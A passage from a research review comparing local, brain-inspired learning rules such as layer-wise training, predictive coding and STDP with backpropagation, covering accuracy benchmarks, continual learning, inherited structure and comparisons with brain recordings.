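*Increasing Width Allows Greedy Layer-wise Training to Rival End-to-End Backpropagation* tests a more restricted scheme with the same objective. Mansur and Zylberberg trained the first layer alone, froze it, trained the second on its output, and so on to the top. They expected wide layers to help because a layer that learns without information from later layers can easily discard something those layers need, and a wider layer has room to keep more.

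Researchers trained four-layer and eight-layer convolutional networks of different widths on CIFAR-10. They scored the features by labelling each test image according to the training images with the most similar features. In the four-layer network, making every layer 32 times wider raised accuracy by 14.76 percentage points with layer-wise training and by 7.97 with end-to-end training. The two methods were almost equally accurate at 16 times the base width, and layer-wise training was more accurate at 32 times in all three runs.

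The researchers note that part of this reversal occurred because end-to-end training lost accuracy late in training. In one run at the greatest width, its accuracy peaked at 77.43% after 260 epochs and fell to 75.39% by epoch 1,000, while layer-wise training reached 78.29% and stayed close to that. When the researchers compared the runs at their best epochs, layer-wise training led by a small margin on average. In the eight-layer network, end-to-end training still led slightly at the greatest width tested, and by more when each run was judged by its best epoch.

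The experimenters chose the training settings to suit end-to-end training, which makes the success of layer-wise training more impressive. However, they chose most of these settings from runs of 200 or 500 epochs on narrower networks, which would not have revealed a decline late in training at 32 times the width. Gradually reducing the learning rate improved end-to-end accuracy in the wider networks, but layer-wise training still did better.

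The trend held in two further checks, each with a single run per width. On CIFAR-100, layer-wise training again outperformed end-to-end training in the widest networks. With another self-supervised objective, SimCLR, the gap shrank but end-to-end training kept a small lead.

The researchers suggest that these results could help explain why the brain has relatively few processing stages with very many neurons in each. Such wide layers need a lot of computing resources, since making every layer 32 times wider multiplies the number of weights between layers by about a thousand. A brain has far more synapses than these networks have weights, so it might be able to support them. However, the experiment supports this explanation only indirectly, because each layer learned through a temporary two-layer network attached to its output, and backpropagation carried errors through that network.

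### How much help the experimenter still gives

Some human guidance remains after the labels are removed. In Barlow Twins and CLAPP++, experimenters decide how to distort the images, and their choices affect what the network learns. The width experiments used random crops, mirror images, changes of colour and conversion to grey. Training a network to treat a red car and a grey car as the same thing teaches it to give colour little weight. This is useful when the test is about kinds of object, but it would be a disadvantage for an animal that has to tell ripe fruit from unripe.

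Animals see different views of an object when they or the object moves. Still photographs don't provide these views, so even latent predictive learning, whose equation describes change over time, was tested on deep networks with pairs of distorted photographs instead. Illing and colleagues used more realistic input, short video clips of 101 human actions. Training each layer separately gave 41.6% accuracy, compared with 36.1% for end-to-end training on the same objective. This is encouraging for local learning, but an untrained network reached 30.5%, and end-to-end training with labels reached 51.5%. The local version also needed many simultaneous comparisons, and the full CLAPP rule would have taken too long to run.

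Another weakness is the small scale of the tests. The strictest layer-local results come from small photographs, and Tiny ImageNet is the hardest dataset on which one of these rules has come close to matching backpropagation. Hyperspherical Forward-Forward failed on ImageNet, so this near-parity may not carry over to larger images.

Experimenters also use labels after training, to score the features by how well they separate categories that the network never had to learn. In the widest four-layer networks, end-to-end backpropagation achieved a lower Barlow Twins loss than local, layer-wise training but classified images less accurately. Scoring the methods on their training objective instead of classification would have reversed their order.

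### Backpropagation without labels

Backpropagation can also learn without labels, so removing them changes its comparison with local rules less than one might expect. In *Barlow Twins* (2021), a 50-layer residual network that learned its features from ImageNet without labels reached 73.2% accuracy with a linear probe, compared with 76.5% for the same type of network trained with labels. Anyone who says a rule failed only because brains do not receive labels should therefore show that it does well without them and compare it with backpropagation on the same unlabelled data.

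Some local rules already come close to backpropagation's accuracy when trained with labels, which is further evidence that labels aren't to blame for every failure. *Scaling Supervised Local Learning with Augmented Auxiliary Networks* (2024) reports accuracy comparable to backpropagation's on several benchmarks. Its method attaches a small helper network to each layer to help that layer learn features that suit later layers. Like the blockwise method, it still uses backpropagation over short distances, inside the helper networks.

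Other rules remain weak without labels. Perin and colleagues also searched for rules confined to a single layer that would minimise a Barlow Twins loss on digits. Training only the last of the three layers gave a loss of 22.47, and backpropagation gave 5.50. The best rules they found reached 17.11, which closed about a third of that gap.

Wu, Delrocq and colleagues tried two established alternatives to backpropagation on the objective of CLAPP's top layer. On STL-10, direct feedback alignment reached 52.30% and predictive coding 36.75%, while end-to-end backpropagation reached about 80% on closely related objectives. The researchers describe these as naive implementations, so better tuning might raise the scores considerably. Neither rule used labels to learn its features, so training on labels cannot explain the gaps of roughly 28 and 43 points.

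## What the test leaves out: continual learning and inherited structure

Removing the labels changes the objective but usually leaves the rest of the training procedure unchanged. The experimenter still shuffles the images, shows each one to the network many times, and starts from random weights. An animal has its experiences in order, most of them only once, and starts life with a brain that evolution has shaped. Either the way the images are presented or the lack of inherited structure could make a rule that suits brains look poor on a benchmark.

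### Continual learning

Shuffling protects a network from catastrophic forgetting, the abrupt loss of old knowledge when it learns something new. *Context Channel Capacity* (2026) traces the first report of the problem to 1989 and calls it a central unsolved problem in machine learning. In *Novelty geometry, plasticity locus, and interference in hierarchical neural networks*, for example, Bindra and Panwar (2026) trained small three-layer networks on the handwritten digits 0 to 4 until the networks labelled 99.2% of unseen examples correctly. They then trained the networks to assign the digits 5 to 9 to the same five labels, with no further practice on the old digits. With backpropagation, accuracy on the old digits fell by 23.8 percentage points in the typical network and by 61.7 in the worst.

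Learning a new task can disrupt an old one because both use the same weights. Suppose a unit adds up two inputs, each multiplied by a weight of 0.5. Task A requires an output of 1 for the input (1, 1), which the unit already produces. Task B requires an output of 0 for the input (1, 0), but the unit outputs 0.5. Training on task B alone lowers the first weight to 0 and leaves the second at 0.5, because the second input is 0. The unit's output is now correct for task B but is 0.5 for task A. Weights of 0 and 1 would solve both tasks, and training on a shuffled mixture of the two reaches them. A benchmark that always shuffles its training data therefore doesn't measure whether a rule forgets less.

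Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, argue that the brain learns in a way that disturbs existing knowledge less than backpropagation does. Backpropagation changes the weights first, and the network's activity changes as a result. In what they call prospective configuration, activity first settles into a pattern that fits the correct output, and the weights then change to reinforce that pattern. Predictive coding works this way when the experimenter fixes the output at its target and lets the activities settle fully.

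Their example is a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an ear injury, so only its expectation about the sound is wrong. They simulated this with one input, one hidden unit and two outputs. Every weight starts at 1 and the input is 1, so both outputs are 1. The targets are 0 for the sound and 1 for the smell.

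With a learning rate of 0.2, backpropagation lowers the input-to-hidden weight and the hidden-to-sound weight from 1 to 0.8. The predicted sound falls to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. But the predicted smell also falls, to 0.8, although the bear had predicted the smell correctly.

Predictive coding holds the input and both outputs fixed and lets the hidden activity h settle where the total squared prediction error is smallest:

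(h − 1)² + (0 − h)² + (1 − h)²

The minimum is at h = 2/3. This leaves an error of −2/3 at the sound and creates a new one of +1/3 at the smell. The weight to the smell therefore rises to about 1.04, which makes up for most of the drop in the hidden unit's activity. After the update, the sound is 0.85 and the smell is 0.97.

Predictive coding takes a smaller step here, but it disturbs the smell output less for the same improvement in the sound output. For each unit the sound output moves towards its target, the smell output moves away from its own by 0.56 units with backpropagation and 0.17 with predictive coding. Song and colleagues measure this with target alignment, the cosine of the angle between the actual change in the outputs and a change straight towards the target. In this example, it is 0.87 for backpropagation and 0.99 for predictive coding.

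Oliviers, Lominadze and Bogacz (2026), in *Understanding Sample Efficiency in Predictive Coding*, worked out why this happens in networks that compute only weighted sums. A small update changes the outputs by an amount proportional to

- backpropagation: Σ_l c_l K_l r
- predictive coding: Σ_l d_l K_l S⁻¹ r, where S = Σ_l K_l

Here r is the output error, and K_l is a table showing how a correction at layer l spreads across the outputs. The numbers c_l and d_l depend on how active the layers are. With backpropagation, the tables turn the change in the outputs away from the direction of r. With predictive coding, if d_l has the same value d in every layer, the tables add up to S, which cancels S⁻¹ and leaves d r, a change directly towards the target. In practice d_l varies, so the cancellation is only partial. Predictive coding has the greatest advantage in deep, narrow or already trained networks,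 where the tables distort the error most.

Song and colleagues then compared the two methods in situations that animals face, tuning the learning rate separately for each. Most tests used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of ten kinds of clothing.

| Situation | Task | Network |
|---|---|---|
| One example at a time | Classify clothing, updating the weights after every picture | 4 layers, 32 units in each hidden layer |
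| Two alternating tasks | Classify five kinds of clothing, then the other five, switching every 4 updates for 84 updates | The same, with five shared outputs |
| Changing labels | Relearn five of the ten labels, which swapped meanings every 64 epochs, for 3,000 epochs | 4 layers, 32 units in each hidden layer |
| Few examples | Classify clothing from a reduced training set | 4 layers, 32 units in each hidden layer |
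| Deep networks | Classify clothing from 60 pictures per category | Up to 15 layers, 64 units in each hidden layer |
| Colour photographs | Classify CIFAR-10 | Small convolutional network |
| Learning from reward | Three classic control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart | 2 hidden layers of 64 units |

Predictive coding did better in all of them. When it learned from one picture at a time, it learned faster and reached a lower final error. On the alternating tasks, it forgot less and relearned faster. The advantage was especially large when the labels kept changing.

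These networks were small by design. Song and colleagues explain that the best fully connected networks for Fashion-MNIST have so many weights that they exceed 95% accuracy whichever rule trains them, so accuracy can't distinguish the rules. That remark is about ordinary training, but size alone might remove the advantage here too. The two-task experiment was also very short. The task changed after every four updates of 32 pictures each, so the test measured fast relearning more than the ability to keep a skill for months.

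More fundamentally, target alignment describes interference only within a single association, such as the bear's expectations about one river, and not between tasks. The two-input unit above forgot task A even though its target alignment was 1, as it always is for a network with no hidden layer. Song and colleagues accept this distinction and expect the brain to have other mechanisms that protect older memories.

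In the digit experiment, Bindra and Panwar found that accuracy on the old digits fell by 22.3 points with ordinary predictive coding, almost as much as with backpropagation. They then weighted each layer's prediction error by a factor called its precision, which they set 500 times lower in the first layer than elsewhere. Almost all the learning now took place in the first layer, and the drop in accuracy shrank to 0.45 points. But backpropagation restricted to the first layer reduced accuracy by only 0.70 points, so the protection came from where the network learned rather than from the learning rule.

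The networks that trained only their first layer forgot less partly because they learned less that was general. On digits they had not trained on, the networks scored 38.3% before the second task. Training every layer by backpropagation raised this to 59.0%, while training only the first layer raised it to 48.0% with backpropagation and 43.0% with predictive coding.

Another way to reduce forgetting is replay, which mixes old examples, real or generated, into the new training data. *Neuroscience-Inspired Memory Replay for Continual Learning* (2025) reports that, when networks with replay learned CIFAR-100 as a series of tasks, forgetting was 12.4% with predictive coding and 24.9% with backpropagation. It also reports an average reduction of 15.3% over three datasets, but its own figures give an average difference of about 9 points, so the result deserves caution until someone repeats it.

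It is still unknown whether the advantage holds in larger networks. Oliviers and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that the evidence for it came largely from small models. One reason is that predictive coding has been hard to use in deep networks. According to *ePC* (2025), deeper networks trained this way often do worse than shallower ones because the signal from the output takes longer to reach their early layers.

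Innocenti (2025), in *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding*, trained networks of up to 128 layers, but only on simple tasks, and concluded that on present-day chips the benefits of predictive coding disappear or require too much computation at large scale. The number of settling rounds grows at least in proportion to the number of layers, so settling a hundred-layer network takes about a hundred times as much computation as a single forward pass. Innocenti extends the conclusion to continual learning on the same computational grounds, without testing it. The amount of computation needed to simulate settling on a chip is also weak evidence about a brain, whose neurons all settle at the same time.

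In June 2026, predictive coding reached full-size ImageNet. Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026), in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, trained a ten-layer convolutional network whose five best guesses missed the right label for 13.23% of images, against 12.2% with backpropagation. This goes well beyond the Tiny ImageNet results that Al Mubasher and Awad list for predictive coding. However, Kerjan and colleagues nudged the outputs slightly towards their targets instead of fixing them there. They let the network settle, nudged the outputs slightly away, and compared the two states. As the nudge gets smaller, the weight changes approach those of backpropagation.

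Song and colleagues had criticised this technique because a tiny nudge keeps the activities from changing much before the weights do, and that change reduces interference. When Kerjan and colleagues instead set the outputs directly to values closer to the target, the network did about as well on CIFAR-100 but clearly worse on ImageNet shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. The version that scales is therefore the one that most resembles backpropagation. It probably forgets about as much as backpropagation does, though Kerjan and colleagues did not test it on a sequence of tasks.

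Recordings from children's head cameras offer a more natural stream of experience than alternating sets of clothing images. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) describes a 2024 model, CVCL, that learned to connect words with images from 61 hours of one child's recordings, about five days of waking life. *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025) extended the work to three children and used automatic transcription to obtain seven times as much data. These results suggest that a child's surroundings contain enough information for a model to learn some words without a curated dataset.

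They do not show that a network can learn from this stream as a child does. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) points out that the earlier models trained on shuffled recordings over many epochs. Shuffling a year of recordings lets a model practise a word from January alongside one from December, which protects it from forgetting, but a child cannot reorder experience this way. CVCL also learned by backpropagation, so its success does not show how a local rule would cope with the same recordings.

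### Inherited structure

Zador thinks most animal behaviour comes from wiring that the genome specifies and learning builds on, so the search for cleverer ways to learn misses most of what makes animals capable. A colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders are ready to hunt as soon as they hatch. Related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and young mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig their own species' burrow. Unsupervised learning could not explain this, because the young mice never had the relevant experience.

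Natural selection can favour innate behaviour because an animal that performs almost as well at birth as it ever will can survive and breed sooner than one that needs a month of practice. Learning is worth the delay when the environment changes too fast for evolution to follow, or when learning eventually leads to better performance. For example, an animal that eats fruit can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it must learn where the local ones are.

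The human genome is too small to list every connection in the brain, however. Zador's calculation starts from the genome's roughly 3 × 10⁹ nucleotides. Each is one of four kinds and so carries two bits, for a total of 6 × 10⁹ bits, or about 750 megabytes. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 synapses each. Naming the target of one synapse takes log₂(10¹¹) ≈ 37 bits, so listing all 10¹⁴ connections would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times what the genome holds. By the same arithmetic, listing the connections of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, would take only about 7 kilobytes.

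A large brain must therefore grow from compact rules, such as "connect to your nearest neighbours" or "repeat this circuit across the cortex". Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck and suggests it may be useful, because a short rule is more likely to suit new situations than a long list of particular connections. Convolutional networks use a similar rule, repeating small filters across an image, which their designers took partly from the visual cortex. This repetition builds in the assumption that an object looks the same wherever it appears.

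The genome is too small to specify every connection in the brain, but it has room for a good deal of visual knowledge. A 50-layer residual network has about 25 million weights, which at eight bits each would take 25 megabytes, around 3% of the genome's capacity. But the genome must also specify the rest of the body, and it affects synapses only indirectly, through development. This calculation therefore cannot show how much of object recognition is inherited. Measuring that requires evidence from young animals.

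Such evidence is hard to interpret, because animals start learning as soon as they can see. *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex* found that activity in the cortex of two-month-old babies already distinguishes categories of object. Babies that young can't have learned the categories from words, but they have already spent hundreds of hours looking at things. *Helpless infants are learning a foundation model* argues that the helpless period is for learning general features that later speed up walking and talking. Babies understand few words before about eight months and can do little that would earn a reward, but they take in a great deal of sound, sight and touch.

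Newborn chicks allow a more controlled test, because experimenters can decide everything a chick sees. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* compared chicks raised in sparse surroundings with self-supervised networks, and found networks that could solve the same object recognition tasks. A general learning procedure can therefore produce skilled recognition from very sparse experience, so a chick's skill soon after hatching does not prove that the skill is inherited. Structure still helped, since convolutional networks were among the more successful. Networks trained on many closely spaced views were also among the more successful.

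Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AGI, puts much more weight on learning than Zador does. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), Byrnes argues that the cortex largely learns from scratch, meaning that its output is useless to the animal until it has learned. The genome still supplies the learning rule, the large-scale wiring, and older structures such as the brainstem and hypothalamus, which produce instincts and rewards. So a newborn colt could walk, and a mouse could flee from a looming shadow, with little help from a trained cortex.

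Much of Zador's evidence fits both views, because it describes how whole animals behave without showing which part of the brain is responsible. Zador also notes that visual and auditory cortex have very similar wiring, as one would expect if a general-purpose circuit learned whatever its input required. The skills that Lillicrap and colleagues list (playing Go, programming and surgery) favour Byrnes's emphasis, because humans could not have evolved specifically to do them.

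Zador's argument can explain why a local rule scores below backpropagation on ImageNet only if inherited structure would help the local rule more than it helps backpropagation. A defender of the local rule can say that it evolved to refine a brain that was already organised, whereas the test started it from random weights. But in the 2018 ImageNet test, backpropagation also started from random weights, and it easily beat feedback alignment.

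A brain with good inherited wiring could plausibly manage with a modest learning rule for everyday refinements. Similarly, evolution strategies improve language models that are already trained, although they are very inefficient at training one from random weights. The argument is weaker for tasks such as programming, where less of the solution could be inherited.

The comparison is also biased towards backpropagation, because even a network with random weights inherits design choices. Engineers developed its architecture, the size of its starting weights and its optimiser over many years, keeping what worked with backpropagation. Innocenti gives the example of normalisation, which most modern deep networks use to rescale their activities so that signals neither fade nor explode across layers. Normalisation seems to conflict with predictive coding, where activities have to settle at their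 own values, so researchers have trained deep predictive coding networks without it.

Innocenti found a partial substitute in shortcuts between layers combined with fixed scaling factors, which multiply the weighted sums in each hidden layer by 1/√(NL), where N is the number of units per layer and L the number of layers. With both in place, networks of up to 128 layers trained stably on handwritten digits and reached about 98% accuracy. Earlier attempts at such depths had failed, and a reader could easily have blamed the learning rule. Even these scaling factors came from research on backpropagation, and Innocenti thinks they are unlikely to be the best ones for predictive coding. The results on wide layers described earlier also suggest that standard network designs may not suit other learning rules, since layer-wise training did best in networks much wider than engineers normally build.

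Optimisers add to the bias. Adam, the most common one, adjusts the size of each weight's steps using running averages of the weight's gradient and of the gradient's square. Innocenti doubts that a brain could carry out Adam or normalisation without backpropagation, because many such techniques need information from beyond the synapse. This objection is stronger for normalisation, which usually depends on the activity of a whole layer, than for Adam, because each of Adam's averages belongs to a single weight and a synapse could in principle store two slow averages of its own history.

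To tell a weak learning rule from missing structure, an experimenter has to vary the two independently. Suppose that, starting from random weights, backpropagation scores 60% on a task and a local rule scores 20%. If giving both networks the same inherited structure raises the scores to 65% and 60%, missing structure was responsible for most of the gap. If it raises them to 65% and 30%, the rule is weak. The experimenter also needs to measure the score with the inherited structure when only a linear probe learns. If that score is already 58%, the local rule added just two points, so its near-parity with backpropagation is little evidence for the rule.

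The source of the structure also matters. If the experimenter creates it by training the network on similar photographs with backpropagation, backpropagation has already done the learning that the local rule was supposed to do. Structure that grows from a short set of wiring rules, or that copies measured anatomy, avoids this problem and is consistent with the genomic bottleneck. The test should also use a task that evolution could not have prepared for, so that the structure does not already encode the solution.

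Bindra and Panwar's digit experiment is a small version of this design. It measures forgetting, and the structure it varies is where in the network learning happens. Switching between backpropagation and predictive coding changed forgetting by at most 1.5 points, while confining learning to the first layer changed it by more than 20 points under either rule.

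## Judging learning rules by brain recordings instead of accuracy

Labels, shuffled data and random starting weights can all make an accuracy test unfair to a brain-like rule. Instead of measuring accuracy, some researchers show the same pictures to a network and to a person or animal, record the responses inside each, and calculate how similar the responses are. A rule can then do well by producing responses like those of the visual cortex, even if the network labels pictures badly.

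### Comparing a network with a brain

The brain's responses can't be matched one to one with the network's. A recording might contain 500 measurements per picture and a network layer 32 units, and nobody knows which unit corresponds to which neuron. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) avoids this problem by comparing which pictures produce similar responses within each system.

Many of these recordings come from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. It measures them in small cubes of tissue called voxels. Suppose that three voxels respond to four pictures as follows:

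| Picture | Voxel 1 | Voxel 2 | Voxel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Cat | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Car | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Mug | 0 | 4 | 2 |

The dissimilarity of two pictures is usually 1 − r, where r is the correlation between their patterns across the voxels. It is 0 for patterns that rise and fall together and 2 for opposite ones. Every pattern here has a mean of 2, and subtracting it leaves (3, −1, −2) for the dog and (2, 0, −2) for the cat. The products of matching entries add up to 10. Dividing by the lengths of the two patterns, √14 and √8, gives r ≈ 0.94, so the dissimilarity is about 0.06.

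The six pairs of pictures fill a dissimilarity matrix, a table with a row and a column for each picture. The researcher then builds the same matrix from a layer of the network and compares the two. With some invented values for the network:

| Pair | Brain dissimilarity | Brain rank | Network dissimilarity | Network rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, cat | 0.06 | 1 | 0.30 | 2 |
| Car, mug | 1.00 | 2 | 0.20 | 1 |
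| Cat, mug | 1.50 | 3 | 0.90 | 4 |
| Dog, car | 1.65 | 4 | 0.70 | 3 |
| Dog, mug | 1.76 | 5 | 1.10 | 5 |
| Cat, car | 1.87 | 6 | 1.20 | 6 |

The final score is usually a rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a pair's two ranks and n is the number of pairs. Four pairs differ by one rank, so ρ = 1 − 24/210 ≈ 0.89. Both systems separate animals from objects, and the score is high.

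Real scores are much lower, partly because recordings are noisy. Researchers estimate the highest score a model could reach by comparing people with one another, for example by correlating one person's matrix with the average of the others.

The main alternative to RSA is an encoding model, which learns to predict each voxel's response from a weighted sum of the network's features. Its score is the correlation between predicted and actual responses to new pictures. An encoding model can give useless features little weight, whereas standard RSA does not reweight features.

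### What recordings suggest about the objective

At first, such comparisons seemed to favour training with labels. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2014), in *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, compared 37 model representations with fMRI from the human inferior temporal cortex (IT) and recordings from monkey IT cells. In both species, IT separates animate from inanimate things and groups human faces with animal faces. None of the unsupervised models reproduced these divisions. A deep convolutional network trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs came closest, and its last layers matched IT almost as well as the noise in the data allowed.

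The winning model was trained with labels, but it also had a different architecture and far more training data than the unsupervised models, which were mostly hand-designed image descriptions and older models of the visual system. No deep network in the comparison had learned from a large image collection without labels.

Researchers have since run that missing comparison. According to *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation*, Zhuang and colleagues found in 2021 that some self-supervised networks predicted the responses of single neurons in monkeys as well as label-trained networks did. This held in V1, IT and V4, an area between them. The successful networks learned to tell individual images apart. Networks that learned to reconstruct images, predict the next video frame or add colour did worse, so removing the labels was not enough to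 match label-trained networks. Training on video from babies' head cameras gave somewhat weaker results.

The divisions that had seemed to need labels also appeared in a network trained without them. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* trained AlexNet, the architecture that had done best in 2014, with the Barlow Twins objective. Some units came to respond selectively to faces, bodies, scenes or written words.

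More recent self-supervised networks are much larger. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) trained versions of DINOv3, a vision model that learns without labels, and used encoding models to compare them with human brain recordings. For the largest version, the average correlation across voxels rose from 0.03 before training to 0.09 after it, and the best voxel reached 0.45. Larger models had higher final scores, from 0.096 with 21 million parameters to 0.107 with 1.1 billion. The most brain-like models were the largest ones trained on the greatest number of everyday photographs.

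A network can therefore match visual cortex well without being trained on labels, which is consistent with the changes that Zhong and colleagues saw in unrewarded mice. None of this is evidence for a local rule, though, because the deep networks in these comparisons learned by backpropagation.

### A comparison of four learning rules

*Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (Leutenegger, May 2026) appeared to show that local rules keep a network more brain-like than backpropagation does. Leutenegger trained small networks with backpropagation, feedback alignment, predictive coding and spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP), in which a synapse strengthens when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weakens when the order is reversed.

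Each network had three convolutional layers, with 32, 64 and 128 filters, and learned from 8,000 CIFAR-10 images for 40 epochs. Leutenegger then compared the networks with THINGS-fMRI, a public set of brain recordings, using 720 photographs of objects that three people had viewed. The original RSA scores for V1, averaged over five training runs, were:

| Learning rule | Before training | After 1 epoch | After 40 epochs |
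|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 0.102 | 0.011 | 0.022 |
| Feedback alignment | 0.089 | 0.044 | 0.019 |
| Predictive coding | 0.093 | 0.070 | 0.064 |
| STDP | 0.097 | 0.067 | 0.059 |

Networks trained with backpropagation lost about 90% of their similarity to V1 in one epoch, while those trained with predictive coding lost 25%. Leutenegger concluded that global error signals destroy brain-like structure that local rules preserve.

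Leutenegger withdrew that conclusion in August because of a software fault. The networks contained normalisation layers, which rescale activities using averages stored during training. In the predictive coding and STDP networks, the fault made these layers use averages from the test pictures instead, which hid the drift the study was meant to measure. After the repair, and using a fixed layer instead of the best-scoring one, the V1 score fell by 0.040 with predictive coding, 0.031 with backpropagation and 0.018 with STDP.

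Ranking the learning rules by brain recordings instead of accuracy gives no better evidence about predictive coding. In this implementation, the first layer's weights changed by only about 2% and the third layer's weights never changed. Leutenegger suspects that the drop came from the normalisation averages rather than the learning rule.

*Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model–Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex* (Leutenegger, 2026) later also cast doubt on whether training harms the match with V1 at all. The networks had learned from images 32 pixels wide, but the test photographs were 224 pixels wide. At 224 pixels, an untrained network scored 0.053 and a backpropagation network 0.023, but at 32 pixels they scored 0.045 and 0.046. Describing each photograph only by its average brightness scored 0.054.

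The lead at 224 pixels depended on how Leutenegger normalised the data. The four-picture example shows how much normalisation can matter. If voxel 1's response were 10 higher for every picture, this would add no information about the pictures, but it would change the correlations between their patterns. The car and the mug would go from the second most similar pair to the least similar, and the score would fall from 0.89 to −0.03. Subtracting each voxel's average response first would prevent this.

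In *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1*, Leutenegger (2026) tried 28 distinct combinations of normalisation and distance measure. The untrained network was clearly ahead in five, the backpropagation network in nine, and the other 14 were inconclusive. In a second dataset with eight people, normalised in the standard way, no combination favoured the untrained network.

An encoding model reversed the May result. Backpropagation networks predicted V1 better than untrained networks and better than networks trained by any of the other three rules, however finely the model divided the image. But all the scores were low. At the finest division, the typical correlation was 0.088 for backpropagation and 0.111 for a description of only the brightness and contrast of each part of the image. Because brightness and contrast predicted V1 better than any network did, the comparison provides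 little evidence about how V1 learns.

### Why similarity does not identify the rule

Better recordings would reduce the noise, but RSA and encoding models would still compare the results of learning, which can be the same for different rules. Abel and Ullman's rule and backpropagation, for example, can make identical weight changes. When they do, neither recordings of the responses nor accuracy can distinguish them.

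Learning rules that change a network in different ways can also be hard to tell apart using brain recordings. In *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (Leutenegger, 2026), accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged from 38.8% with feedback alignment to 75.0% with backpropagation. Yet the four rules did not differ significantly in their similarity to the lateral occipital complex (LOC), a region that responds to objects. Backpropagation scored 0.008, and predictive coding and STDP each scored 0.004. Each person's matrix had a mean correlation of only 0.018 with the average matrix of the other two people, so the study could easily have missed real differences.

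Similarity to brain recordings can also change while the learning rule stays the same. Every version of DINOv3 learned by backpropagation, yet the similarity scores varied with the model's size and training. If a local rule scored higher than backpropagation in a different network, the architecture or the training images might explain the difference.

A network can partly resemble early visual areas without any learning, because even random convolutional filters pick up local brightness and contrast, which also drive V1. A high similarity score in these areas is therefore little evidence for a learning rule unless it beats the scores of both an untrained copy of the network and a simple description of the image. In LOC, the network trained with backpropagation scored higher than the untrained one, and it still did so when Leutenegger standardised the network's units.

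Recordings made throughout learning should be more informative than one made at the end. *Identifying Learning Rules From Neural Network Observables* (2020) trained many simulated networks with different rules and trained classifiers to recognise the rule from summary statistics. Changes in activity during training were enough to separate broad classes of rule, even in architectures the classifiers had not been trained on. Activity was also more reliable than synaptic strength when the measurements were noisy or covered only some of the units. In a real brain, however, the rule is unknown, so nobody can check the classifier's answer against it.

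### Searching for backpropagated errors

Some researchers look for the learning signals in the brain. If a brain carried errors backward through a separate stream of neural activity, recordings should contain traces of that stream. *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images* (Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues, 2026) calculated the error signals that backpropagation would send through DINOv3 for each picture, then tested whether they predicted human brain activity. It used fMRI to locate the activity and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields, to time it.

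The error signals predicted brain activity, and adding them to the network's ordinary responses improved the predictions. They helped most in higher visual areas and between 0.5 and 1.7 seconds after the picture appeared. Seven other vision models, some trained with labels and some without, gave similar results.

The timing did not fit backpropagation, though, which sends errors to the last layer first and the early layers afterwards. The error signals from all layers matched the brain best at the same moment. Their locations did not follow the network's order either. The ordinary responses of early layers matched early visual areas, as expected, but the error signals showed a weak trend in the opposite direction (r = −0.27, p = 0.04).

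Raugel and colleagues conclude that brains and deep networks probably learn by fundamentally different mechanisms. Their result is evidence against a separate backward stream that copies the layer-by-layer order of backpropagation, but much weaker evidence against O'Reilly's theory. In that theory, the error is a change over time in the same neurons that represent the picture, so there is no separate stream to find. The participants were also only looking at pictures, and the errors came from DINOv3's objective, which their brains may not share.

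### Synapses that respond to rising activity

The most direct support for O'Reilly's theory is the stimulation experiment mentioned near the start. Jang, Flores and colleagues (2026), in *Synaptic Plasticity as a Function of the Temporal Derivative*, tested the rule

Δw = x⁺y⁺ − x⁻y⁻

where x and y are the activities of the sending and receiving neurons. The minus sign marks the first 100 milliseconds, which stand for a prediction, and the plus sign marks the next 100, which stand for the outcome. If both neurons go from 25 to 50 hertz, the change is proportional to 50 × 50 − 25 × 25 = 1,875. The reverse order gives −1,875, and a constant rate gives zero.

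The researchers worked with slices of mouse brain. They stimulated the incoming fibres at 25 or 50 hertz while injecting a weak or strong current into the receiving neuron, and repeated each 200-millisecond pattern ten times. About half an hour later they measured the strength of the connection relative to its starting value:

| Pattern | Number of neurons | Relative strength (± standard error) |
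|---|---|---|
| 25, then 50 hertz | 12 | 1.42 ± 0.15 |
| 50, then 25 hertz | 18 | 0.73 ± 0.10 |
| Constant 25 hertz | 12 | 1.12 ± 0.15 |
| Constant 50 hertz | 11 | 1.09 ± 0.08 |

The first two rows are the strongest evidence. Both patterns contain the same total activity, but the connections changed in opposite directions, and the difference of 0.69 is nearly four times its standard error. A Hebbian rule that depends only on total activity cannot explain this. Under such a rule, connections would also strengthen most at a constant 50 hertz, but O'Reilly emphasises that no net change occurred there. The comparison between the rising pattern and constant 50 hertz is less secure and needs repeating with more neurons, because the rising pattern's result was only 0.33 higher, just under twice the standard error of the difference.

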